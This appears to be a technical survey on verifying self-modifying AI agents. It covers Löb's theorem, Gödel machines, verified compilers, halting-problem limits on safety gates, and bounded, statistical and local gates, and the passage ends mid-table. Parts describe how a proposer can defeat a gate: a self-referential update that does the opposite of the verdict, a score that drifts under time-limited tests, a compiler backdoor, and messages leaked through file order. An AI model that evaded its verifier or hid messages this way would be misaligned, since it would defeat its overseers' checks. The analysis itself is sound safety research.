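Löb's theorem, which misled the agent in the five-and-ten problem, is more specific. It concerns each statement φ separately:

$$T \vdash (\Box_T\,\varphi \rightarrow \varphi) \;\Longrightarrow\; T \vdash \varphi$$

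So T can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) gives the standard proof, which uses a self-referential sentence ψ that means "if ψ is provable, then φ".

1. Suppose ψ is provable. Then T proves "if ψ is provable, then φ", because that is what ψ means.
2. T also proves that ψ is provable, since checking a proof is a finite calculation. It can combine the two and prove φ. T can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "if ψ is provable, then φ is provable".
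3. By assumption, T proves "if φ is provable, then φ". It therefore proves "if ψ is provable, then φ".
4. But that is ψ, so T has proved ψ, and it can also prove that ψ is provable.
5. From steps 3 and 4, T proves φ.

Now let φ be "deleting every backup is at least as good as the successor's fallback". If T could prove that all its own theorems are true, it would also prove φ and the same statement about every other action, so the verifier would accept any plan.

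ZFC is almost certainly consistent, so agents that use it avoid this disaster. But they face the Löbian obstacle: they can't carry out step 3, so the old agent can't use the argument to approve its successor, even if the successor is obviously safe.

The obstacle also affects machines that never rewrite themselves. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes a machine that is allowed to take an action once it has proved a statement A. The machine builds an assistant that uses the same formal system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can infer that A is provable, but it can't conclude that A is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it can already infer that the check will succeed.

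Designers could tell the machine to act on a proof of "A is provable" as well as on a proof of A. But the machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. It then would not be permitted to act, even though a proof of either half would have been enough.

### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares use a simpler example to show why designers shouldn't just program the agent to trust its successors. An agent wants someone or something to press a button, no matter when. At each step the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step, with the same code.

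The agent reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent doesn't need to press it now. The agent reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button.

In the formal version, the fallback is to press the button, which is worth 1. Waiting is worth whatever the agent achieves at the next step. If the agent can prove that its next version does at least as well as the fallback, it can prove that waiting is worth at least 1. The verifier then accepts the wait, even though waiting forever is worth 0.

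A small penalty for each delay would block this particular argument, because the agent could no longer prove that waiting is as good as pressing now. But the penalty wouldn't make the underlying theory consistent.

When the agent and its next version both use ZFC, the agent can't prove that the next version is trustworthy, so it presses the button itself. The Löbian obstacle is useful here because it keeps the agent from procrastinating, and a designer who removes it has to prevent that some other way. Fallenstein found almost the same paradox in a system by Christiano and others that uses probabilities instead of formal proofs.

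### A stack of theories, and an endless sequence

The obstacle arises when an agent and its successor use the same theory, so one solution is to give the successor a weaker one. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that everything T₀ proves is true. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. All these theories are consistent if a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists.

An agent that uses T₇ can prove that a successor using T₆ is safe. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on down to T₀. This argument can therefore justify only seven rewrites.

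Designers could start higher in the stack, but a faster agent would use it up sooner. An agent that started at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ and rewrote itself once a second would reach T₀ in less than 12 days. Each version can also prove less than the one before, even though the rewrites are meant to improve the agent.

Fallenstein found a sequence in 2013 that never runs out. It contains infinitely many theories, each of which proves only true statements, and each theory can rely on the next:

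$$T_n \vdash \forall k:\; \Box_{T_{n+1}}\,\varphi(k) \rightarrow \varphi(k)$$

This doesn't contradict Gödel, because no theory in the sequence proves its own consistency. However, the rule covers only statements of the form "for every number ℓ, ψ(k, ℓ) is true", where a program can decide whether ψ(k, ℓ) is true for any given k and ℓ. If a program can compute how the environment behaves, ψ can be "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world" or "up to week ℓ, the firm still has a copy of every file".

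"Somebody will press the button one day" doesn't have this form, because no amount of waiting could show it to be false, so the rule doesn't let an agent rely on a successor's proof of it. The rule lets an agent trust a successor's proof that something bad will never happen, but not a proof that something good will eventually happen.

The original target theorem isn't of the required form either, since expected utility may depend on an unlimited future. Fallenstein and Soares rewrite it so that the agent receives utility between 0 and 1 at each step t, multiplied by a weight γₜ. The weights shrink fast enough to have a finite total. The agent must prove that, for all M and N,

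$$\sum_{t=0}^{M} \gamma_t\,EU(o,a,t) + \sum_{t=M+1}^{\infty} \gamma_t \;\ge\; \sum_{t=0}^{N} \gamma_t\,EU(o,\text{fallback}(o),t)$$

The left side adds the plan's utility up to step M to the most it could gain afterwards. The right side is the fallback's utility up to step N. If the inequality holds for every M and N, the plan is at least as good as the fallback over the whole future. A program can check the inequality for any given M and N if the utilities and weights are computable fractions and the sum of the weights is also computable.

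Fallenstein and Soares state that this leads to a result like their original successor argument, but they don't give the full proof. If the result holds, an agent can approve an unlimited series of successors, as long as each one moves to the next theory in the sequence and the agent's model of the world is computable.

### Gödel machines

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the best-known self-rewriting agent, the Gödel machine, in 2003. It searches for a proof that a change to its own code would increase its expected utility, and makes the change when it finds one. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) classes it as a "proof-carrying gate", a check that admits only changes with a suitable proof. No such gate for general programs can accept every safe change and reject every unsafe one, but a designer might settle for one that rejects every unsafe change and some safe ones.

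In Fallenstein and Soares's terms, a Gödel machine is a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. It therefore faces the Löbian obstacle directly. If the new version uses the same theory as the old one, the old one can't prove that theory consistent, so it can't approve the rewrite by the usual argument. It could accept only versions that use weaker theories, as in the stack.

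The machine also can't prove that any change is strictly better than the fallback of carrying on as before, because it can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If the theory were inconsistent, a machine that carried on could prove anything, and its suggester might happen to use this to get the best possible policy accepted.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It considers an ideal agent that already chooses the best policy and changes its code only for a strict improvement. If the agent discounts the future at a constant rate and nothing in its environment can read or alter its program, it has nothing to gain from modifying itself and never does. This result is reassuring about the agent's goals, but a real agent has limited computing power and can gain a lot from faster code.

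### Programs that check proofs about their replacements

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the principle "if a statement is provable, it is true" in the theorem prover HOL4 with a practical case in mind. In their example, an operating system can install new versions of itself but must never overwrite a certain file. Its developers could require each new version to keep the old installation procedure and to come with a proof that it won't overwrite the file. They would then need to establish only once that the proof checker is sound and that what it proves is true.

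The harder case is an update that also changes the installation procedure. The proof must then cover every later update the new procedure might accept, so the developers need a principle they can apply repeatedly.

HOL4 uses higher-order logic (HOL). Fallenstein and Kumar put a formal copy of HOL inside HOL itself and wrote a program that matches statements in the outer logic to their inner copies. A statement proved in the inner logic is true in every model of that logic, including one that their program builds to match the outer logic. The matching statement in the outer logic is therefore true as well. Building this model requires assuming that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists.

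The inner logic can't use that assumption again, so the principle works only once. To repeat it, Fallenstein and Kumar assume a tower of these cardinals, each larger than the last. Let LCA(t) mean that there is a tower of height t, and let Safe(t, v) mean that version v and any updates it permits behave safely for t updates. Their extended principle is

$$\Box\,[\forall t:\; LCA(t) \rightarrow \mathrm{Safe}(t,v)] \;\Longrightarrow\; \forall t:\; LCA(t+1) \rightarrow \mathrm{Safe}(t,v)$$

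The conclusion needs a tower one level higher than the proof does. But each update also leaves one fewer to cover, so the two changes cancel out. The developers can therefore verify the system for any number of updates, which the stack from T₇ to T₀ doesn't allow. To do this, they have to assume that towers of every finite height exist. A Mahlo cardinal, a still larger infinity, would guarantee this. Set theorists often study Mahlo cardinals, but ZFC can't prove that one exists.

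Fallenstein and Kumar describe a more modest approach, used by a theorem prover called Milawa. Milawa can replace its entire proof checker if it receives a proof that the old checker could prove everything the new one accepts. Nobody has to prove that either checker is sound. Anyone who trusted the first checker can trust its replacements for the same reason, but no replacement can prove anything the first could not.

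Kumar and Fallenstein's unfinished agent applies these ideas in Botworld, a simulated world where self-modification is an ordinary move. So far, this work has shown more about how much effort the method takes than about how well it works.

Smaller programs are easier to let rewrite themselves safely. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) presents an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, which can change its own rules if each change passes a gate. The proposer, which might be a person, a search procedure or a language model, must supply a Lean proof that the change is a conservative extension, meaning it adds to the language without altering what already works.

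In the interpreter's notation, the first item in a bracket normally acts on the rest, so (+ 1 2) gives 3. One accepted change lets a number in first position multiply the others, so (2 3 4) gives 24 and (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because (+ 1 2) would then give 6 and no proof could show that existing results stay the same.

The interpreter also has a second level that runs the first, a third that runs the second, and so on. The rules for the gate at each level are stored one level up, and a program can change them only by passing the gate there. The system can therefore modify its own safeguards, but every change is checked. People still have to trust Lean and the policy they start with. They also have to decide whether they want a new behaviour, because a policy that preserves old behaviour doesn't settle that. In the storage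 planner, for example, it would protect every working feature but wouldn't rule out a bad new one.

### Compilers that improve themselves

A compiler translates a program from one language into another, usually from human-readable code into processor instructions. A verified compiler comes with a proof that the translated program always behaves like the original. Because a compiler is itself a program, a suitable verified compiler can translate its own source code, and the proof then covers the result. By induction, the proof also covers every later version produced this way.

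People prove the theorem once, so no version has to prove that its own logic is sound. The successor can run faster or use less memory, but it must still behave like a correct compiler. This is why the method avoids the Löbian obstacle, and why it wouldn't suit a planner whose successor is supposed to find different plans.

CakeML is a verified compiler that can compile itself. CompCert, the best-known verified compiler, can't, because it compiles C programs but isn't written in C. Even for a compiler like CakeML, self-compilation alone offers little improvement. If a compiler always produces the same output from the same input, the second round of self-compilation just repeats the first.

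A challenge problem from 2026 is therefore more demanding. The task is to build a compiler that compiles itself, searches many alternative programs in parallel for the best one, and comes with a proof that it is safe. Such a compiler would use extra computing power much as an AI does, and researchers could study it with little risk.

In 1984, Ken Thompson explained how a compiler could insert a backdoor into another program and insert the same trick into all later versions of itself. Once the altered compiler was installed, its author could delete the trick from the source code, and nobody reading that code would find it. A proof about the source code alone would miss it too, which suggests that a proof about an agent's rewritten code has to cover the instructions that the processor actually runs.

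A correct translation may also leak information. Many different programs can behave like the original, so a compiler that serves several customers could choose between them in a way that reveals one customer's code to another. The storage suggester could likewise send a message through the order of its files. The time the compiler takes might also leak information, even if its output doesn't. Researchers have dealt with some of these leaks by proving that a compiler's choices depend only on information that isn't secret. More generally, they could define a set of safe, fixed behaviours and let the system choose one, so that this single choice is the only thing they can't predict.

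### Weaker forms of trust

Some researchers have tried to weaken the logic instead. Ahrenbach notes that the proof of Löb's theorem needs self-referential sentences, two standard rules of reasoning, and positive introspection (if an agent believes something, it also believes that it believes it). Standard logics of knowledge and belief already have the two rules and positive introspection, and Ahrenbach shows that allowing self-referential sentences makes these logics contradictory.

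He offers two "Löb-safe" logics without positive introspection. In the stricter one, an agent believes a statement only if it considers it possible that it knows the statement. This may be a reasonable account of human belief, but it's hard to see how it would help a suggester-verifier agent. A theory such as ZFC necessarily has positive introspection. Its proofs can be checked within the theory, so whenever it proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable.

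Weaver keeps ordinary arithmetic but adds the notion of an "assertible" statement, roughly one with a perfect justification. His system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, but it has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible", so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. If the original theory of arithmetic is sound, the system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible.

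A machine could then act on whatever it proves to be assertible, including the results of an assistant that uses the same system, which would solve the problem of the assistant's report. Designers would still have to check that this broader permission doesn't let the machine put off pressing the button.

Demski and colleagues drop proofs and consider agents that maximise expected utility. They build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. They say an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that self.

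Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. One version chooses a complete policy in advance:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, E_p(u \mid \pi^* = \pi)$$

Demski and colleagues consider an agent that chooses everything in one calculation, using its utility and its beliefs before any observation. They assume that the agent's rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks or whether it modifies itself. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is then an equally good one that doesn't, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues aren't satisfied with this result, because such an agent doesn't have to trust a later self it can't predict.

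Another version chooses its response to each situation separately, which comes closer to Vingean reflection but may fail to coordinate its choices. Suppose the agent chooses a red or green button, forgets what it chose, and then chooses again, knowing that this is its second turn. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance that it chooses red on the other turn is more than two-thirds, it will choose red on this one. Such an agent might benefit from rewriting itself to choose a whole policy at once.

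If Demski and colleagues assume that such coordination failures never occur, they can prove that this version has no incentive to modify itself. They call that assumption bold and unjustifiable, and sketch another theorem with narrower assumptions. One is that each modification changes only one response. Another is roughly that the agent expects its later choice to be as good as the best combination it can identify now.

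An unsigned online manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, points out that this theorem assumes an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The manuscript tries to extend the theorem to agents that learn, arguing that an agent's errors about its later choices add up without magnifying one another, and that under certain conditions their average falls to zero over time. Even if the argument is right, an agent that makes one bad rewrite in a million steps has a tiny average error, but that rewrite might remove its safeguards for good.

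*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also gives up exact verification. It has the agent judge a successor by its behaviour in a simulation of limited length, and accepts approximate trust over that period. The agent can always get an answer, because a limited simulation always finishes. But this method doesn't rule out a successor that behaves well throughout the simulation and badly afterwards. An agent with more computing power could run longer simulations, though its successor might also get better at recognising them.

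In *Coherent Care*, Demski writes that he has many ideas for improving the theorems and has had trouble narrowing them down.

### Leaving the verifier alone

A commenter on Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* asked whether safety researchers need to solve the Löbian obstacle at all, since they could keep part of the system fixed and let the rest become very powerful. In the suggester-verifier design, the suggester can rewrite itself any number of times because the guarantee doesn't depend on how it works. The designers would prevent it from changing the verifier, the theory, the definition of expected utility and the fallback.

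*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes a system of this kind for mathematics. The agent rewrites its own tools and its procedure for finding proofs, but a fixed version of Lean checks whether each proof is correct, so the agent can't improve its results by changing how it reports them. The agent also doesn't need to predict its own future behavior, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on what the agent does later.

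An agent often needs to show that its own later decisions will be sensible. Suppose the storage planner wants to move half the archive this month and the other half next month, and the firm benefits only if both moves happen. To prove that the first move is worthwhile, the planner has to show that it will act sensibly next month. It will still be using the same theory then, so it faces the Löbian obstacle even though nobody has changed its code. The firm can avoid this by having the planner submit both moves as one fixed plan. But the planner then can't use what it learns along the way to improve the second move, unless the plan already specifies how it should respond.

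## What no verifier can decide, and which restrictions restore a guarantee

No verifier can correctly report, in finite time and for every program the planner might write, whether running the program would ever destroy the storage firm's backups. This is true even if nobody can alter the verifier, and however much computing power the firm buys. The verifiers described so far mostly avoid this limit by working through a short list of states or checking a proof that somebody else has found.

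### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program halts if it eventually stops running. A program that only prints "hello" halts, but one that counts upwards forever doesn't. The halting problem is to work out, from a program's text and its input, whether the program will halt. A program decides a problem if it always stops and gives the right answer. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide the halting problem for every program and input.

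Suppose somebody had written such a program, H. A programmer could then build H into a new program, G, which takes the text of any program as its input:

1. G uses H to find out whether that program would halt if it received its own text as input.
2. If the answer is yes, G runs forever.
3. If the answer is no, G halts.

When G is given its own text as input, it runs forever if H predicts that it will halt, and halts if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist. A faster computer makes no difference, because the argument doesn't depend on how H works or how long it takes.

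Anyone who runs a program that halts will eventually see it stop, but a program still running after a billion steps might stop at the next one. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that safety rules can have the same asymmetry. Watching a program will reveal any violation of "never delete the backups", because the deletion happens at a definite step, but no procedure can eventually clear every program that obeys the rule. Watching can't even confirm every violation of "every customer eventually gets an answer", because a customer who has waited a year may get an answer tomorrow.

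Even a short program can be very hard to judge. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a plan tests these numbers one after another and deletes the backups if it finds a counterexample. The plan is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle tested a plan of this kind for up to a million steps, and it passed every time.

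Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what programs do. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem covers only properties of behaviour, so it doesn't apply to "has fewer than 100 lines", which a verifier can check by counting.

Gumbau Mezquita gives the standard proof. Suppose a verifier could decide whether any program has the property "answers every request". Choose a program q that has it. To find out whether some program M halts on an input w, write a new program that handles each request in two steps:

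1. Run M on w, without letting it affect anything else, and ignore the result.
2. Answer the request as q would.

If M halts on w, the new program behaves just like q and has the property. If M runs forever, the new program never reaches the second step and produces no output. A verifier that could decide whether the new program has the property could therefore also decide whether M halts on w, which no program can do for every M and w. Some properties, such as "never deletes the backups", hold for a program that does nothing. For these, the same argument works with a q that lacks the property.

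### What Alfonseca and colleagues proved

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses this reasoning to show that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether running it will cause harm. Suppose a function Harm(R, D) could decide whether a program R would harm people when given D, a description of the state of the world. The paper constructs a program, HaltHarm, that runs a program T on an input I and does something harmful if T halts. Deciding whether HaltHarm harms people would therefore decide whether T halts on I, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

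The paper's title claims more than this. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, and conclude that no algorithm can solve "the containment problem". But they call a machine containable only if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A locked room or a missing password blocks harmful and harmless actions alike, without having to predict harm. It may fail for other reasons, but not because of the halting problem. The researchers even rely on such a barrier in their proof, where they assume that running T can't hurt anybody while T is isolated from the outside world.

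The theorem also allows proofs about particular programs, as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge points out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, anyone can predict the behaviour of a program that just prints "I am not dangerous" and stops.

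Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They accept that formal verification works for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they think a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change can't be so restricted. CSER answers that engineers could build even a very capable AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. CSER has the better argument, because the storage planner's suggester could use any programming language to search for a plan, as long as the firm carried out only plans in a much simpler language. But CSER concedes that complex programs can have consequences that nobody foresees in practice.

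### A candidate that is good if rejected and bad if accepted

Nobody has much reason to write HaltHarm, but an agent that can predict its verifier might write a more troublesome program. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues model an agent that proposes updates to itself. A verifier called a gate checks each update and must always stop and either accept or reject it. The gate is sound if it accepts only updates that raise the agent's score, and complete if it accepts every such update.

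They use a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and it scores 0 otherwise. The current agent, p, scores 0. The proposed update, q, runs the gate on itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

$$q(0) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the gate accepts } q \\ 1 & \text{if the gate rejects } q \end{cases}$$

To do this, q needs access to its own text, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a programmer can write such a program. The gate then has two options:

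- If it accepts q, then q outputs 0 and scores 0. The gate has accepted an update that is no improvement, so it isn't sound.
- If it rejects q, then q outputs 1 and scores 1. The gate has rejected a real improvement, so it isn't complete.

The same argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as one program can score higher than another. For example, a new version of the storage planner could run the verifier on its own code, delete the backups if the verifier accepted it, and save the firm €6,000 if the verifier rejected it. A sound verifier has to reject this version, which costs the firm nothing because the program would save money only if rejected.

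Moser and colleagues show that even a less demanding gate is impossible, one that only has to search a list of proposals and return one improvement if the list contains any. This holds even if the gate can read the code that generates the list. Suppose the list contains q followed by endless copies of p, and q now outputs 0 if the search returns q and 1 otherwise. If the search returns q, then q scores 0 and isn't an improvement. If it doesn't, then q scores 1 and is the only improvement on the list, so the search has either returned a copy of p or wrongly reported that it found nothing.

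Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose the gate flips coins, always stops, and gives the wrong verdict on any update with probability at most one third. Because it always stops, there are only finitely many possible sequences of flips for each update. A program that flips no coins can run the gate on every sequence, calculate the probability of acceptance, and accept the update if this is at least one half. That program would always be right, which we have just seen is impossible.

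Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists. A proposer can also learn to predict a hidden gate's verdicts from its past ones. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person isn't a program that always stops with an answer. Moser and colleagues see this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automated loop.

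### How much a sound verifier leaves

A verifier can be sound by rejecting every plan, or complete by accepting every plan. Rejecting every plan would leave the storage firm with its fallback forever, so a sound verifier's usefulness depends on how many good plans it accepts.

Pérez-Acle proves that any sound set of rules n bits long fails to clear some safe program of about n bits, so if the firm's rules fill one megabyte, they will fail to clear a safe program of about one megabyte. Longer rules can clear more programs but never all of them. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that such hard cases come from adversarial design and are not typical. This is more reassuring about ordinary software than about plans from a powerful suggester.

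Pérez-Acle suggests giving the gatekeeper the easier task of checking plans against a list. The list must be checkable, include every plan the gatekeeper must allow, and exclude every plan it must refuse. For the storage firm, the list would include the routine file moves the firm needs and exclude any plan that destroys a backup. Other safe plans could be included or left out.

An agent that keeps improving itself must pass its verifier many times. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for this case. Let δₙ be the share of unsafe changes that the verifier accepts at step n, and TPRₙ the share of safe changes that it accepts. The conditions are

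$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \delta_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \mathrm{TPR}_n = \infty$$

The first limits the total risk, and the second rules out a verifier that eventually rejects almost everything.

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tested 18 classifiers against these conditions. Each was trained on labelled examples to tell safe changes from unsafe ones in a small neural network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. One classifier accepted 37% of the unsafe changes. Another, retrained every 50 steps, accepted only about 2% of the unsafe changes but also only 1% of the safe ones, and it rejected everything after step 42. Scrivens concludes that all 18 fail. An experiment with a few hundred steps can't establish what an infinite sum does, but the first classifier clearly accepted too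 many unsafe changes and the second too few safe ones.

### Testing within fixed limits

Designers can restore both halves of the guarantee by limiting the tests. In a third theorem, Moser and colleagues describe a gate that considers at most B proposals, waits a limited time for each, runs each for at most T steps, and returns the first one that beats the current agent within those T steps. This gate always stops, returns only proposals that raise the time-limited score, and finds an improvement if the B proposals contain one and all arrive in time. The self-referential trick no longer works, because q would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so q would run out of time and score 0.

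This guarantee can require a lot of computation. With 1,000 proposals and a million steps for each, the gate may need a billion steps. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must spend nearly the whole time limit on some plans, so there is no general shortcut. If an agent interacts with its surroundings, the gate must also check every possible sequence of observations. Ten possible observations at each of 20 steps give 10^20 sequences.

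The guarantee also covers only the first T steps. If a plan is a script that runs once, the firm can stop it after T steps, so the guarantee covers the whole run. But the firm can't do this with a new version of the planner that has to keep working for years.

Over many updates, a gate with a time limit can approve a steady decline. Suppose the planner must be able to restore ten archives, and the gate allows one hour for each. The original planner can restore all ten, but each takes two hours, so it scores 0. Each update then lets the planner restore one archive within minutes but leaves it unable to restore another at all.

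| Updates accepted | Restored within an hour (test score) | Restored in two hours | Never restored | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates because each one raises the test score, but the firm can then restore only half its archives. This example follows a general construction by Moser and colleagues, in which there are 2k tasks and the time-limited score rises from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k.

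None of these updates reads or predicts the gate, so blocking the self-referential trick doesn't prevent the decline. Moser and colleagues built the example to fail, so it doesn't show how often real updates drift like this. A three-hour test would have caught the first update, which would have scored 9 against the original's 10. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend occasionally using a larger limit, but they don't know how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of these checks.

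### Plans and proofs that a verifier can always check

The firm could instead require plans in a language simple enough for the verifier to judge every plan. A plan might be a list of at most 100 commands of the form "move file A to disk B", with no loops. Every such plan stops, and the verifier can work out exactly what it does to a finite model of the disks. Shields also rely on a finite model. However, some useful plans become harder or impossible to write. For example, a plan couldn't include "keep copying until the copy matches the original", and would have to set a maximum number of attempts.

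A finite problem can still be too large to check. Chess has a finite number of positions, about 10^44 according to Gumbau Mezquita, so a program could in principle find the right move in every one, but no real computer could search them all.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a gate small enough to check completely. A program confirmed that, for all 72 reachable inputs, the gate follows five rules, including one that the system can't edit its own acceptance criteria. With this gate in place, a small model raised its accuracy on unseen problems from 20% to 70%. The check doesn't show that the tests that produce the gate's inputs measure the right thing.

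If the proposer has to supply a proof with each plan, as in the suggester-verifier agent, the plans can be written in any language. A program can always finish checking a finite proof, so the verifier never has to solve the halting problem. However, it rejects good plans that come without a valid proof, such as the earlier plan for removing duplicates.

Such a verifier always misses infinitely many improvements. A computer could list every update the verifier would ever accept by going through all possible proofs in order. But no computer can list every real improvement, because under the simple score above, knowing that q improves on p requires knowing that p will never output 1, and no program can list all the programs that never output 1. If the verifier missed only finitely many improvements, its designers could add them by hand to get a complete list, which is impossible. A stronger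 suggester can reduce this loss but cannot eliminate it.

Where nobody can find a proof, designers might accept statistical evidence. *SGM* (2025) limits the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement, and divides this allowance among all the tests. Suppose the limit is 5% and each test gets half of what remains. The first test may have a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting a change, and the tenth only about a 0.005% chance. The total stays below 5% however many changes the agent proposes, but only if each test's error rate stays within its allowance. Later tests generally need more data because their allowances are smaller.

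### Permitting only small changes

Designers can also start from a version they trust and allow only small changes to it. Suppose that version is safe with a margin m, meaning that its behaviour would have to shift by at least m before it did any harm. Suppose also that moving its parameters by a distance d shifts its behaviour by at most L × d. Every version within a distance of

$$r = \frac{m}{L}$$

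is then safe too. The verifier only has to measure how far the parameters have moved, which takes very little computing. When the agent reaches the edge of this region, its designers test it properly and draw a new region around the new version.

Scrivens tried this on the robot controller, with m = 0.326 and L = 44.6, which gives a radius of about 0.0073. The verifier accepted all 500 small changes, and none was unsafe. Scrivens also derived bounds on L for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters.

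The safe region can become very small. When a simulated robot arm had to avoid obstacles, the region's radius fell from 0.084 to 0.005 over ten rounds, and the arm stopped improving. Scrivens had only estimated L in that experiment, and in one of five runs the verifier accepted six unsafe changes out of 400.

Scrivens then tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. The fine-tuning changed only about 1.26 million added parameters. The verifier accepted 158 of 200 steps (79%) on distance alone. The other 42 each triggered a safety test, and the model passed them all.

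Scrivens detected no violations, but this result depends on the value used for L and the definition of "safe". Scrivens estimated L from samples and multiplied the estimate by five as a safety margin, but didn't prove that the result was high enough. "Safe" meant only that the model passed a test of ten adversarial prompts. Scrivens says the experiment tests the mechanism, not whether those prompts measure safety adequately.

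Scrivens repeated the experiment with 50 prompts. The verifier accepted 75.5% of the steps, but the model failed 20 of the 49 safety tests, and Scrivens recorded the final model as unsafe. At least one of the conditions had probably failed by then. Scrivens takes the similar acceptance rates as evidence that the mechanism works with any safety test. But the verifier checks only distance, so it could accept a similar share of steps whether or not they were safe. The 79% is therefore better evidence that the method saves testing than that it keeps a language model safe.

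### Can a general AI have a lasting guarantee?

Gumbau Mezquita draws broader conclusions from the theorems of Turing and Rice. One is that no verifier can certify every general AI infallibly, completely and quickly. This is correct, and the suggester-verifier agent is consistent with it, because its verifier isn't complete. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that a verifier can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe.

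The other conclusion, that only a "narrow" AI (one that has stopped changing what it computes) can have a lasting certificate of safety, doesn't follow from the theorem it rests on. The theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's next update will preserve a given property. Somebody may still be able to prove that a particular program's next update will preserve it.

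One counterexample uses the property "answers every request" and an update rule that depends on a program's answer to the request 0. If that answer is even, the update adds 2 to all the program's answers. If it is odd, the updated program never answers anything. The rule meets the theorem's conditions because it makes some programs lose the property. But if a program starts by answering 0 to every request, successive updates change its answer to 2, then 4, then 6. Every update changes what the program computes, yet a short proof by induction shows that it will always answer.

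This program is far from a general AI, but the suggester-verifier agent's guarantee also holds no matter how often its suggester rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the theorem may no longer apply if designers limit which updates a system can make.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that only a general AI could supervise another general AI, so every supervisor would need its own supervisor. The argument assumes that a weaker supervisor judges a system only by its responses to a limited set of inputs. Testing does have this weakness, because somebody could always construct a system that responds well to those inputs and badly to others. But a proof checker checks a proof about the system's code. The proof can cover infinitely many inputs in a few lines, and the checker doesn't have to be as capable as the system.

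Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that advanced AI can be made safer but never completely safe, although he accepts that people can verify a simple program for noughts and crosses from its source code. The storage firm can't have complete safety either. Its model and specification may still contain mistakes, but the firm can reduce these, and they have nothing to do with the halting problem.

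## Giving the suggester more power against a fixed verifier

Most firms check an AI agent's work with a test suite, a human reviewer or a second model rather than with formal proofs. All three sometimes accept a bad plan, and how often they do depends on the suggester as well as the verifier.

Suppose the storage firm has a verifier of this kind. One per cent of the suggester's plans are good, and the verifier accepts all of them. Another 50% are bad in a way that it sometimes misses. Its false acceptance rate for these, meaning the share of them that it accepts, is 2%. The remaining 49% are so obviously bad that it rejects every one. Out of 10,000 plans, it accepts 100 good ones and 100 bad ones, so half the plans that the firm carries out are bad. If g is the share of good plans, b the share of subtly bad ones and f the false acceptance rate, then

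$$\text{share of accepted plans that are bad} = \frac{b f}{g + b f}$$

A better suggester can reduce the share of bad plans among those accepted, even if the verifier stays the same. If half its plans are good and the other half are subtly bad, the verifier accepts 5,000 good plans and 100 bad ones, so only about 2% of accepted plans are bad. But the firm can also use extra computing power in ways that don't help or that make things worse.

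| Use of the extra power | Share of executed plans that are bad |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Draw more plans and carry out the first that passes | 50% |
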